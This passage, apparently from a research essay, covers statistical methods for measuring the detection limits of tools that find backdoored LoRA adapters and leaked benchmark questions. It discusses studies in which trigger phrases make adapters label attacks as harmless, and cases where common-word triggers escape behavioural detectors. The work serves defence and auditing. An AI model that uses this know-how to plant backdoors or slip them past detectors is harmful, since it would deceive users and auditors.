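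In the middle case, the claim about the 5% dose fails, but activations still raise an alarm at a fifth of the dose the judges needed. The rise from 28% to 45% is some evidence against the last case, because retraining noise alone should not grow with the dose. A straight line through those two points gives a drift of 11% at zero dose. But noise differs between training runs, and two points without replicates cannot show how much of the rise is chance. Chen and colleagues' results on the same Llama-3.1-8B model are a reason to take the noise seriously, although they used a different measure and their figures do not carry over.

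The comparison with the judges is also uneven. The judges had to flag a noticeable share of the replies for it to count as a detection, while any drift in the activations counted. A fair comparison would give both tools the same false-positive rate. The experimenter could average the judges' scores over all 400 questions and set a threshold using the averages of clean adapters. A small drop in the average might then be detectable at doses well below 50%, even if few individual replies looked alarming.

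Training about twenty more clean adapters would do much to settle the question, and adapters for models of this size take little compute to train. Each should have its own seed and have 5% of its good advice replaced by other good advice, because the 5% adapter also differs from the original clean one in 5% of its examples. The drift between these new adapters and the original clean one would give the threshold.

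*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, provides better evidence for the general claim. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and measured how much more active it became after finetuning on 6,000 examples. When 5% of the examples were bad, its activity had already risen substantially, but the models still scored 0% on the test for misaligned behaviour. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code. A change in one feature's activity, unlike a distance, can be negative, so chance differences between clean models need not add up to an apparent effect. The feature also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. But the researchers had picked it out of 2.1 million features because it tracked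 misalignment in models they already knew to be misaligned, so the result applies to an auditor who knows which feature to watch. Measuring a detection limit for this feature would still require a threshold set on models trained only on correct examples, with a range of seeds and subjects.

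## Measuring the detection curve and its limit

Running a tool on planted models gives a count of alarms at each strength. To get a detection limit from those counts, the experimenter fits a curve to them, finds the strength at which it reaches 95%, and works out how far chance could have moved that figure. Engineers who inspect aircraft parts for cracks have a well-developed method for this. Their field is called non-destructive testing because the inspection must leave the part usable, and they call the detection curve a "probability of detection" curve. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a widely used guide, defines the aim as finding the largest crack that an inspection can miss, rather than the smallest it can find.

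### The formula

The chance of an alarm at planted strength x is

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x).

- γ is the false-positive rate, which the experimenter sets with clean models.
- λ is the share of models that the tool misses however strong the planted signal is.
- F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as the strength increases.

Psychologists fit the same formula to tests of eyesight, where γ is the rate of lucky guesses and λ the rate of slips by people who saw the letter clearly. For F, a logistic function of the logarithm of strength is a convenient choice:

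F(x) = 1 / (1 + (m/x)ˢ),

where m is the midpoint and s the slope. Tools A, B and C had curves of this kind, with γ and λ both zero.

For example, a hypothetical tool might have γ = 5%, λ = 0, a midpoint of 2% poisoning and a slope of 3. At a poisoning rate of 1%, (m/x)³ is 8, so F is 1/9 and the chance of an alarm is 0.05 + 0.95/9, or about 16%. The tool would have raised almost a third of those alarms on a clean model too.

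Solving the formula for x gives the strength at which the tool raises an alarm with probability d:

x = m × ((d − γ) / (1 − λ − d))^(1/s).

For d = 95%, the fraction is 0.90/0.05 = 18. Its cube root is 2.62, so the detection limit is 2.62 × 2%, or about 5.2%. The limit depends strongly on the slope; with the same midpoint and a slope of 1, it would be 36%.

### Fitting the curve

In practice, the experimenter does not know the midpoint or the slope. Suppose they train 24 models at each of five poisoning rates and run the invented tool on every model.

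| Poisoning rate | True chance of an alarm | Alarms in 24 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.5% | 2 |
| 1% | 15.6% | 4 |
| 2% | 52.5% | 13 |
| 4% | 89.4% | 21 |
| 8% | 98.5% | 24 |

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood. A program tries many values of m and s and keeps the pair that makes the observed counts most probable. If the tool raises k alarms on n models at some rate, that rate contributes

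k × ln P + (n − k) × ln(1 − P)

to the log-likelihood, and the program looks for the largest total. With γ held at 5% and λ at zero, the best fit has a midpoint of 1.96% and a slope of 2.9, which gives a limit of 5.2%.

The estimate of 5.2% agrees almost exactly with the true limit, but other counts that could easily have come up would have given a different estimate. To find the range of plausible limits, the program moves the limit away from 5.2% in small steps and refits the curve at each step. The limits for which the log-likelihood falls by less than 1.35 from its value at 5.2% form a 90% interval, which here runs from 3.9% to 8.0%. The upper end is the figure to report for 95% confidence that the true limit is no higher. The Department of Defense prefers this likelihood-ratio method for hit-or-miss results because its bounds come closer to their stated confidence than those of the older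 Wald method, which assumes that the estimates follow a bell curve. Aircraft engineers usually quote an upper bound of this kind, written a90/95, which is a crack size that the inspection finds at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence.

The example uses 120 planted models, which requires a lot of training if each is a large model but not if each is a small adapter. When each result is recorded only as detected or missed, the Department of Defense recommends inspecting at least 60 sites with flaws and says that 120 give a much more precise estimate. It also asks for at least three times as many sites without flaws.

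In the 1980s, engineers spaced crack sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, for example by making each size twice the one before. The handbook now recommends even steps on an ordinary scale, which put more cracks near the size that the inspection finds 90% of the time. An AI experimenter can use both methods, spacing signal strengths by a constant ratio in the first sweep and then testing strengths of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% in a second round to pin down a limit near 5%.

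The limit also depends on the shape of the curve. In one of the handbook's examples, fitting the curve to crack length gives an a90/95 of 0.197 inches, and fitting it to the logarithm of length gives 0.211 inches. The handbook warns against trying different curves until one gives a small limit. The experimenter should therefore choose the curve before seeing the alarms and report it with the limit. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) covers the same kind of analysis.

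Pooling different kinds of flaw can make a detection limit look far more certain than it is. The Department of Defense gives real data from inspections of four different engine disks. Treated as one set, the data gave an a90/95 of 132 mils (thousandths of an inch). Allowing for differences between the disks raised it to 788 mils, although the best estimate of the crack size with 90% detection was 60 mils both times. The smaller bound reflects uncertainty about the average of those four inspections, while the larger reflects uncertainty about the next inspection. Pooling several base models or several kinds of trigger causes the same problem in AI tests. It is safer to fit a curve to each kind first and pool them only if the curves agree.

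### Curves that level off or fall

The fit above set λ to zero. With the same midpoint and slope, the limit would be 7.1% if λ were 3% and 9.0% if λ were 4%. If λ is 5% or more, the curve never reaches 95%, so the tool has no 95% detection limit.

The data in the example cannot rule that out. The tool caught all 24 models at a poisoning rate of 8%, but a tool that misses 11% of strongly backdoored models would still catch 24 in a row about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that λ is below 5%, the experimenter needs the tool to catch all of 59 models with very strong plants. Without that result, the experimenter should report λ = 0 as an assumption.

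If λ exceeds 5%, the experimenter can report the level at which detection stops rising and a limit for a lower detection probability. With λ at 10% and the other values as before, the invented tool detects 80% of models at a poisoning rate of 3.9%. The detector in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* seemed to level off at about 79%, so λ would be about 21% and the detector would not have even an 80% limit. The experimenter should also examine the missed models. If they all have the same kind of trigger, the tool probably has two separate curves, one for that trigger and one for the rest.

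Some tools detect very strong plants less often than moderate ones, and a rising logistic curve cannot fit that drop. Suppose the experimenter in the example trains 24 more models at a poisoning rate of 16% and the tool flags only 12. Fitting the curve with λ free would then make it level off below 95% and give no limit, although the tool flagged every model at 8%. The drop is very unlikely to be chance, because a tool with 95% detection would flag 12 or fewer of 24 models less than once in a billion tests. (A drop to 21 would be unremarkable, since that tool would flag 21 or fewer about 12% of the time.) The experimenter should fit only the rising part of the curve and report a range: detection reaches 95% at a poisoning rate of about 5.2%, remains high at 8% and has fallen to 50% at 16%. More rungs between 8% and 16% would show where detection starts to fall.

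### More queries or more models

The sample sizes in these fits are numbers of models. Many tools query each model several times, but those queries don't add to the sample size.

The earlier rule for reading a model's answers, that n × p must be about 3 for a 95% chance of catching the behaviour, is an approximation. The exact chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 30 queries, the auditor has a 96% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in 10% of replies, a 79% chance if it appears in 5% and a 26% chance if it appears in 1%. The 95% detection limit is a rate of 9.5% of replies. These figures assume 30 different prompts, or at least replies that vary, because a model that always gives its most likely answer gives the same reply each time it gets the same prompt.

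It also assumes that seeing the behaviour once is enough to flag a model. If clean models show the behaviour in 1% of their replies, this rule wrongly flags 26% of clean models. Requiring two occurrences lowers the false-positive rate to about 4% but raises the detection limit from 9.5% of replies to about 15%.

As with clean models, extra queries to one planted model don't show how much such models vary. Suppose that at a certain poisoning rate, half of all training runs produce a model that shows the behaviour in 20% of its replies, and the other half produce one that shows it in 0.1%. Sending 30 queries to each model then catches 51% of the models, nearly all of them from the first half, whereas the formula gives 96% if applied to the average rate of about 10%. Sending 300 queries to each catches only 63%. An experimenter who trained just one model would conclude that the tool nearly always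 works or nearly always fails, depending on the seed.

An experimenter who sends 30 queries to each of 20 models has 20 results for the detection curve, not 600. The number of queries per model is part of the tool's description, because changing it changes the curve.

### When the tool catches every model, or none

A tool that flags every model tested at a single strength may still have a true detection rate below 100%. If it flags all n independently trained models, the lowest plausible detection rate is 0.05^(1/n). If it flags none of them, the highest plausible rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is also the bound on the false-alarm rate when no clean model is flagged.

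| Models tested, all flagged | Lowest plausible detection rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Published tests often use three models at each strength, which is too few to tell us much about the detection rate at any one strength. If a tool flags 29 out of 29 models, we can be 95% confident that its detection rate is at least 90%. If it flags 59 out of 59, we can be equally confident that the rate is at least 95%.

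*Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes NASA's requirement that inspections of critical metal parts on crewed spacecraft detect 90% of flaws of the relevant size, with 95% confidence. An inspector who uses a non-standard method has two approved ways to show this, which are to inspect at least 40 to 60 flaws of different sizes and fit a curve, or to inspect at least 29 flaws of one size. The test at one size needs fewer flaws, but it doesn't show how small a flaw the inspector could find.

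A perfect score is also hard to get. A tool that detects 95% of models, more than the required 90%, will flag 29 out of 29 only 23% of the time. A tool that detects 99% will do so 75% of the time. An experimenter who expects an occasional miss can plan a larger test, since 45 out of 46 or 59 out of 61 also support a detection rate of 90%. The experimenter has to choose the size in advance, because adding models after a miss until the numbers look good enough would make the stated confidence false.

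These tests are cautious. If the experimenter plants backdoors at a poisoning rate of 5.2%, exactly the invented tool's limit, the tool has only a 5% chance of flagging all 59. That chance reaches 50% at a poisoning rate of about 8.6%. A passed test supports the claim that the limit is no higher than the tested strength, but the true limit may be well below it.

If the tool gives a score instead of a simple alarm, fewer models may be enough. Koshti and colleagues describe a method for cases where an engineer cannot make 29 flaws. It uses the average and spread of the scores, so a score far above the threshold counts for more than one just above it. The detection rate is at least 90%, with 95% confidence, if

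mean − k × SD

is above the alarm threshold. The factor k depends on the number of models and is 2.07 for 15. Suppose 15 backdoored models have an average suspicion score of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The result is 0.284, just above the threshold of 0.282 from the earlier example, so 15 models do the work of 29. With ten models, k is 2.36 and the same average and spread would not pass. The method needs scores that follow a known distribution, usually a bell curve, and that rise with the size of the flaw. For an AI tool, the experimenter would have to check both.

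### Predicting a limit before the test

An experimenter who knew the limit in advance could avoid running a test that is too small. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* tries to predict the limit for audits that look for leaked test questions. In these audits, the planted strength is α, the share of a test's questions that the model saw in training. The tool scores each question, for example by how predictable its wording is to the model.

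If the scores of unseen questions follow a distribution P₀ and those of seen questions follow P₁, the scores of a partly leaked test follow a mixture:

Q = (1 − α) × P₀ + α × P₁.

The average test score therefore shifts by α times the difference between the averages of P₁ and P₀. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of the scores on unseen questions gives the efficacy e, which measures how well the score separates seen questions from unseen ones. In an audit of m questions, the standard error of the average score is that standard deviation divided by √m, so the shift equals α × e × √m standard errors.

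As in Currie's derivation, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate lies 1.645 standard errors above the clean average. For an 80% chance of detection, the true shift must lie another 0.84 above it. The smallest detectable share is therefore about

α = 2.486 / (e × √m).

With an efficacy of 0.5, an audit of 400 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a 25% leak. Detecting a 5% leak at the same rate takes about 9,900 questions, far more than most tests contain. For a 95% chance of detection, the constant is Currie's 3.29. The leak must then be 33% for 400 questions to detect it, and a 5% leak takes about 17,300 questions. If the efficacy is 0.1, 500 questions are not enough to detect a leak even when the whole test has leaked.

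The formula also treats the clean average as known. If the auditor estimates it from only 250 clean questions, the error in that estimate sets a minimum for the detection limit. With an efficacy of 0.5, the smallest detectable leak stays above 31% however many questions the auditor checks.

The researchers tested these predictions on short passages of text that a model had or had not seen. They measured efficacy on some passages and predicted the detection rate on others. In six combinations of model and text source, the predicted power curves, which give the detection rate for each leaked share and sample size, matched the observed ones well, with an R² of 0.83 to 0.98 and an average error of 3 to 11 percentage points. But the seen and unseen passages in these six combinations came from different collections, and a classifier given only the text could tell them apart with an AUC of about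 0.95. The result therefore supports the arithmetic but is weak evidence that the scores detected memorisation.

For a stricter test, the researchers split a single collection at random, trained a model on one half and checked that the text alone did not reveal which half a passage came from. Nine combinations passed their checks. The researchers then used the formula to calculate how many passages they would need to detect a 20% leak 80% of the time. Actual detection rates fell short in all nine, ranging from 1% to 74%.

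According to the formula, only 14 to 72 passages were needed. With so few, the average score need not follow a bell curve, and the researchers' permutation test was somewhat stricter than the formula assumed. They suspect these two causes but did not measure their effects separately. A change in efficacy between the two sets of passages was probably not the main problem, since efficacy changed by a factor of at most 1.35 in related experiments.

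Their repair was to simulate the audit instead of relying on the formula:

1. Draw scores at random from the passages set aside for calibration, with 20% from seen passages and the rest from unseen ones.
2. Run the actual test on them and record whether it raises an alarm.
3. Repeat this many times at each sample size, and pick the smallest size that reaches 80% detection with a margin for error.
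4. Confirm the choice on calibration passages that played no part in steps 1 to 3, and increase the size if it falls short.

For GPT-2 and passages from Wikipedia, the formula gave a sample size of 31 passages, which had a detection rate of 69%, while the simulation gave 104 passages, which had a rate of 92%. The simulation produced a sample size for eight of the nine combinations. Detection rates reached 80% in six of them and 79% in the other two, which was too close for the researchers to tell whether those two had fallen short. The samples were somewhat larger, up to twice the size the audit turned out to need. For the ninth combination, no sample size passed the simulation. The formula had given 22 passages for that combination, and the audit detected the leak 1% of the time.

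Before training 120 models, an experimenter can plan a detection curve in the same way: assume a midpoint and slope, generate random alarms from them, fit the curve and see how widely the estimated limits scatter. The simulation takes minutes and may show that the planned signal strengths are poorly placed.

### Limits belong to the whole decision rule

Most audits do more than compare one score with one threshold. They may also require a minimum sample, a second check or a person's agreement before they report a flaw, and each requirement can raise the detection limit. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how much one such safeguard raises it.

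Their audit also looks for leaked test questions, but it relies only on whether the model's answers are right. For each public question, they prepared two rewrites with the same answer. If the model does better on the public wording than on the rewrites, it may have seen the public wording in training, or the rewrites may be harder. To allow for harder rewrites, they wrote control questions that had never been public, rewrote those too, and measured the gap that rewriting alone produces.

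A simple rule would report a leak whenever the interval for the public gap lies above zero. The full rule subtracts the control gap and a further margin of two percentage points in case the control questions differ from the public ones. It reports a leak only if the result is still above zero after allowing for the uncertainty in both gaps. The researchers planted advantages of known size in simulated audits based on the results of five real models. They used two tests, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions).

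| Test and rule | Public questions | Control questions | 5-point advantage | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, simple rule | 200 | none | 53% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| GSM8K, full rule | 200 | 60 | 0% | 5% | 23% | 58% |
| GSM8K, full rule | 800 | 200 | 6% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| ARC, simple rule | 200 | none | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ARC, full rule | 200 | 40 | 2% | 11% | 34% | 64% |
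| ARC, full rule | 800 | 200 | 21% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

With 200 public questions, the safeguard cut detection of a ten-point advantage from 96% to 5% on GSM8K and from 100% to 11% on ARC. On GSM8K, the 95% detection limit is just under 10 points for the simple rule and above 20 for the full rule. Even with 800 public questions and 200 control questions, the full rule's limit is between 10 and 15 points. Increasing only the number of control questions to 200 raises its detection of the ten-point advantage on GSM8K from 5% to only 13%. One reason is that the full rule simply adds the uncertainties of the two gaps, although independent errors partly cancel.

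The safeguard is useful because the simple rule cannot distinguish a five-point advantage from rewrites that are five points harder. On GSM8K, rewrites that much harder would make the simple rule report a leak in a clean model about half the time. When the researchers planted no advantage, the full rule reported a leak in at most 0.4% of audits. An auditor may well prefer the full rule, but must then quote its detection limit, not the simple rule's.

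A sample-size requirement can have an even larger effect. With fewer than 200 public questions, Opoku and Banahene switch to a wider interval that requires no assumption about how the gaps are distributed. On GSM8K with 100 questions, the audit using this interval never detected a ten-point advantage and detected a 20-point one only 4% of the time. The experimenter must therefore run every planted test with all of the audit's rules applied.

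These limits are measured in points of the gap between accuracy on public questions and accuracy on rewrites, which captures only part of a leak's effect. When Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 leaked GSM8K questions each, accuracy on the leaked wording rose by 25 points compared with questions they had not leaked. Accuracy on rewrites the models had never seen rose by 19 points, so the gap was only 6. If that ratio held for larger leaks, a ten-point gap would correspond to a leak that raised accuracy by about 40 points, though the ratio is very uncertain. On ARC, where the rewrites kept the original answer options, one leak raised a model's accuracy by 49 points on the public questions and 51 on the rewrites, which left no gap for the audit to find. Neither more questions nor a less cautious rule would help detect a leak of that kind.

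## A worked example with backdoored adapters

Adapters are small enough for one person to train dozens of them, as Travis Lelle did for *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, so they suit a complete test. The published figures are detailed enough to work through the whole procedure, from checking the planted signal to stating a limit. Most of the adapters modify Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to label each user prompt as an attack or harmless. The backdoored adapters label an attack as harmless if it comes after a particular phrase, which cites a document from a numbered series of technical standards.

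### Checking the backdoors

Lelle added the poisoned examples to a clean training set of 546 examples, so a poison count of 15 is a poisoning rate of 2.7%, and a count of 24 is 4.2%. The attack success rate is the share of 60 new attacks that the adapter labelled harmless when the trigger came first.

| Poison count | Adapters | Average attack success rate | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
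| 0 | 1 | 2% | |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | |
| 10 | 1 | 2% | |
| 15 | 3 | 31% | 9 points |
| 16 | 3 | 31% | 7 points |
| 17 | 3 | 39% | 8 points |
| 18 | 3 | 46% | 14 points |
| 19 | 3 | 56% | 6 points |
| 20 | 3 | 73% | 17 points |
| 21 | 3 | 79% | 16 points |
| 22 | 3 | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 3 | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 3 | 94% | 6 points |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | |

Adapters trained with up to 10 poisoned examples, like those trained with none, labelled at most one of the 60 attacks as harmless, so a detector that does not flag them has not missed a working backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between about 94% and 97% regardless of the number of poisoned examples, so a standard accuracy test would not reveal even the strongest backdoors.

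Results varied most across seeds between 18 and 22 examples, although they were close at 19. Lelle attributes the spread to the choice of examples to poison. But each seed also determined the adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, so these causes can't be separated. The dip at 22 examples is probably chance, because with a standard deviation of 22 points, the average of three adapters has a standard error of about 13.

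### From four clean adapters to a threshold

Lelle's behavioural detector tries 21 phrases in turn. It puts each one before every attack in the test set and records the share of attacks that the adapter labels harmless. Two statistics summarise the 21 rates:

outlier gap = highest rate − average rate

mean attack rate = average rate

A backdoor that responds to one phrase produces a large gap and a small mean, while one that responds to many phrases also raises the mean. For one adapter with 20 poisoned examples, the highest rate was 53% and the mean 9%, a gap of 0.44. With 50 examples, the highest rate was 100% and the mean 32%, a gap of 0.68.

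The outlier gap could in principle shrink as a backdoor gets stronger, which would be a hook effect. If a backdoor responded equally to every phrase, the highest and average attack rates would be the same and the gap would be zero. None of the adapters came close to that, but on a larger model the gap fell from 0.85 with 20 examples to 0.71 with 50, while the mean attack rate rose from 0.15 to 0.29. Using both statistics guards against this.

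For each statistic, Lelle set the threshold at the highest value among four clean adapters. The thresholds were 0.025 for the outlier gap and 0.008 for the mean attack rate when the list of phrases excluded the trigger, as it would for an auditor who does not know the trigger.

A gap of 0.025 corresponds to fewer than two wrong answers. If a clean adapter mislabels one of the 60 attacks after one phrase and makes no other mistakes, its gap is 0.016. A second mislabeled attack after the same phrase increases the gap to 0.032, and the detector raises a false alarm. Because each threshold is based on only four clean adapters, it has a one in five chance of flagging the next clean one. If an auditor raises an alarm when either statistic is too high, the chance of a false alarm could be up to two in five.

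Lelle got such a false alarm in a later experiment in the same study, when a clean adapter tested with a longer list of 45 phrases had a gap of 0.031. A longer list gives a clean adapter more chances to make two mistakes after the same phrase, so a threshold set with one list may not suit another.

Lelle first picked a threshold of 0.10 by hand. With the trigger removed from the list, that threshold would have caught only about 80% of the backdoored adapters. The threshold of 0.025 caught them all.

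### Two curves for one detector

The main test used the 30 adapters with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Lelle scored them with three lists of phrases: the full list, the list without the trigger, and a list with no citations from the trigger's series.

| Phrases tried | Statistic | Threshold | Caught, 15–19 examples | Caught, 20–24 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | Outlier gap | 0.025 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
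| All 21, including the trigger | Mean attack rate | 0.009 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 20, without the trigger | Outlier gap | 0.025 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 20, without the trigger | Mean attack rate | 0.008 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 15, none from the trigger's series | Outlier gap | 0.028 | 10 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 15, none from the trigger's series | Mean attack rate | 0.006 | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

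Removing the trigger made no difference because the model had learned to respond to the name of the series rather than the exact citation. In an adapter trained on 25 poisoned examples, new citations from that series in the same format activated the backdoor 92% of the time. Similar citations of other standards activated it 20% of the time, and random rare phrases did so 3% of the time. The weak response to other standards explains why the last list still caught the stronger backdoors.

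With related phrases, the detector caught all 30 adapters, which suggests a detection limit below 15 examples, the lowest count in this group. At that count, the backdoor worked only 31% of the time on average. The exact limit is unknown because the group has no adapters with 11 to 14 examples, where the backdoor probably starts to form.

Three adapters with 15 poisoned examples each are also too few for a confident claim. Catching all three shows only that the detector finds at least 37% of such adapters, at 95% confidence. If the detection rate never falls as the number of poisoned examples rises, we can pool the results. At the same confidence level, catching all 15 adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples shows that the detector finds at least 82% of adapters with 19. Catching all 30 adapters with 15 to 24 shows that it finds at least 90% of those with 24.

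With unrelated phrases, the outlier gap missed one adapter at 15 examples, two at 16, one at 17 and one at 19. If we fit a logistic curve to these results, assuming no false alarms and no misses at very high strength, the 95% detection limit is about 20 examples. The upper bound at 95% confidence is about 28, which is beyond the strongest adapters in the group.

Without a fitted curve, the perfect score at 20 to 24 examples supports a detection rate of at least 82% with 95% confidence, because 0.05^(1/15) is 0.82. If detection never falls as the count rises, this lower bound applies to adapters with 24 examples. An auditor may therefore claim an 80% detection limit of at most 24 examples, but not a 95% limit of 20, which is only the best estimate.

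Even the 82% may be too high, because it treats the 15 adapters as independent. Lelle used the same three seeds at every count. Among the adapters with 15 to 19 examples, the outlier gap missed four of the five from one seed but only one of the ten from the other two. If adapters with the same seed tend to resemble each other, 15 adapters from three seeds provide less evidence than 15 from separate seeds. The seed with four misses may have produced weaker backdoors, and plotting detection against each adapter's attack success rate would show whether it did.

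Using both statistics helps a little. The outlier gap missed five of the 30 adapters and the mean attack rate missed four. Three adapters were missed by both, so flagging an adapter when either statistic raises an alarm would catch 27. This rule would also raise more false alarms.

Lelle also tried two older types of detector on three clean adapters and three backdoored with 15 poisoned examples. A simplified version of Neural Cleanse separated the two groups perfectly. STRIP adds unrelated text to an input that contains the trigger and treats steady answers as a sign of a backdoor. It ranked the adapters exactly backwards (AUC 0.0), because the clean adapters consistently labeled the attacks correctly while the backdoored ones wavered between the two labels. With so few adapters, a random score would separate the groups perfectly, in either direction, 10% of the time.

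### A detector that reads only the weights

Lelle also looked for signs of the backdoor in the adapter's weights, which an auditor can check without running the model or guessing the trigger. An adapter for this model changes 196 weight matrices. For each matrix, the detector calculates the root mean square of the changes, a measure of their typical size. The score is the standard deviation of these 196 values, so it rises when an adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

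The four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001), and the 30 backdoored ones scored between 1.062 and 1.119. The ranges do not overlap, so the AUC is 1.000. The score also flags every adapter that the behavioural statistics missed when they used unrelated phrases.

However, the score was also above the clean range for the adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, whose backdoors did not work. The adapter with 10 examples scored 1.113, while those with 20 averaged 1.085. The score may therefore reflect some other effect of the poisoned data, such as the extra examples or their wrong labels. Clean adapters trained with the same number of extra, correctly labelled examples would help test this. Evidence of poisoned training could still be useful to an auditor, but it does not show that the adapter has a working backdoor.

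### Other models, adapter sizes and triggers

Lelle repeated parts of the study on a larger Qwen model and on Llama 3.2 1B, which is from a different family. Some of the new adapters also had a rank other than the original 16. Rank determines how many weights an adapter has. Every AUC in the table is for the same weight-based score.

| Base model and rank | Average attack success rate | AUC of the weight-based score | Clean and poisoned adapters compared |
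|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 92% with 23 examples | 1.000 | 4 and 30 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 96% with 15 examples | 0.65 | 4 and 19 |
| Llama 1B, rank 16 | 71% with 25 examples | 0.56 | 3 and 3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 53% with 25 examples | 1.000 | 3 and 3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 100% with 25 examples | 1.000 | 3 and 3 |

**Delivered strength.** The 7-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor from fewer examples. Five poisoned examples had no effect on the smaller model but gave the larger one attack success rates of 3%, 15% and 58% with three different seeds. With 10 examples, the average was 85%. In Souly and colleagues' tests, by contrast, models of very different sizes needed about the same number of poisoned documents. A detection limit expressed as a number of poisoned examples may therefore not carry over to another base model, even for the same task and trigger.

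**Behavioural thresholds.** Lelle tested the outlier-gap threshold of 0.025 on seven 7B adapters, one clean and six backdoored, and it classified all of them correctly. The weakest backdoored adapter had five poisoned training examples, a gap of 0.38 and an attack success rate of 58%. Lelle did not run the detector on the other two adapters with five poisoned examples, which had attack success rates of 3% and 15%, so the test provides little evidence about weak backdoors on the larger model.

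On Llama, the same threshold passed one clean adapter and flagged all three backdoored ones, including one whose backdoor worked only about 30% of the time. Phrases that were unrelated to the trigger on Qwen often activated the backdoor on Llama, because Llama had learned to respond to the trigger's first word, a common word that also began several of those phrases. In the two adapters with stronger backdoors, phrases that began with the same letters as the trigger worked 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other phrases. Whether a phrase counts as related to a trigger therefore depends on the base model as well as the trigger.

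On the 7B model, the weight-based score ranged from 0.578 to 0.632 for clean adapters and from 0.573 to 0.642 for poisoned ones. Failed backdoors do not explain the overlap, because adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had backdoors that worked 96% of the time, yet their average score was 0.613, the same as the clean average.

The cause seems to be variation between seeds. On the 1.5B model, poisoning raised the average score by 4.2 standard deviations of the clean scores, more than the 3.29 in Currie's formula for the detection limit. On the 7B model, it raised the average by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Training more clean adapters would give a more precise estimate of the variation between seeds but would not reduce it.

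The failure may be specific to the 7B model. In a comment under *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* on Hugging Face, Lelle reports that the AUC returned to 1.000 on a 14B Qwen model.

On Llama, four other weight statistics separated the clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. This is weak evidence, because Lelle tried 19 statistics on only three adapters of each kind, and a useless statistic has a 10% chance of separating so few. The results for ranks 8 and 32 are more convincing, because the original score separated the groups in the same direction at both ranks. However, the threshold for rank 16 flagged none of the rank 8 adapters and all of the rank 32 adapters, including the clean ones. Adapters normally come with a file that states their rank, so an auditor can choose the right threshold if someone has measured one for that rank.

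In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) found that weight-based detection can work on several models if it is calibrated separately for each. For each of three base models, they trained a detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, using 20 measurements of the weights. Each detector then correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new backdoored ones. At 95% confidence, that supports a detection rate of at least 94% and a false-positive rate of at most 6% for adapters like those tested.

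No single measurement did as well. The overall size of the weight changes had an AUC of only about 0.6, and the best measurement varied by base model. Changing the rank only modestly affected how well the groups separated. The test adapters used the same two triggers as the training adapters, so the detectors were not tested on a new one. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not report attack success rates. Some of their adapters had a poisoning rate of 1%, and in Lelle's study a similar rate produced no working backdoor on the 1.5B model.

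Lelle also planted a second, longer trigger, made mostly of common words, in three adapters for the 1.5B model. With 25 poisoned examples, it worked 67% to 90% of the time. When the list of phrases included the trigger or close variants of it, the outlier gap was at least 0.62 for every backdoored adapter. When the list left them out, the gaps were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean adapter scored 0.029, so no threshold on the outlier gap could separate the backdoored adapters from the clean one. The mean attack rate did slightly better, with two of the three above the old threshold of 0.008 and the third right at it.

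The backdoor responded to several words of the phrase together and hardly at all to other kinds of phrase. The estimated limit of 20 examples with unrelated phrases therefore applies only to the first trigger. For the second trigger, the outlier gap has no demonstrated detection limit, even though the backdoors worked most of the time.

### Stating the result

A report on the outlier gap could state the result like this:

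We measured detection limits for rank 16 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using one task and one trigger. The alarm threshold was the highest score of four clean adapters, so the false-positive rate could be as high as 53%. With phrases related to the trigger, the detector caught all 30 adapters with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Its 90% detection limit is at most 24 examples, at 95% confidence, and may be below 15. With unrelated phrases, it caught 10 of 15 adapters with 15 to 19 examples and all 15 with 20 to 24. Its 80% detection limit with these phrases is at most 24 examples, and our best estimate of its 95% detection limit is 20. With 20 poisoned examples, the backdoor works 73% of the time. These limits assume that detection does not fall as the number of poisoned examples rises and that adapters sharing a seed are independent. With a second trigger and unrelated phrases, the detector did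 not separate backdoored adapters from clean ones.

Several additional runs would make these claims firmer, starting with the cheapest:

1. Run the behavioural detector on the existing 7B adapters with 3 to 10 poisoned examples and all three seeds. This requires no new training and would show how the detector handles weak backdoors on that model.
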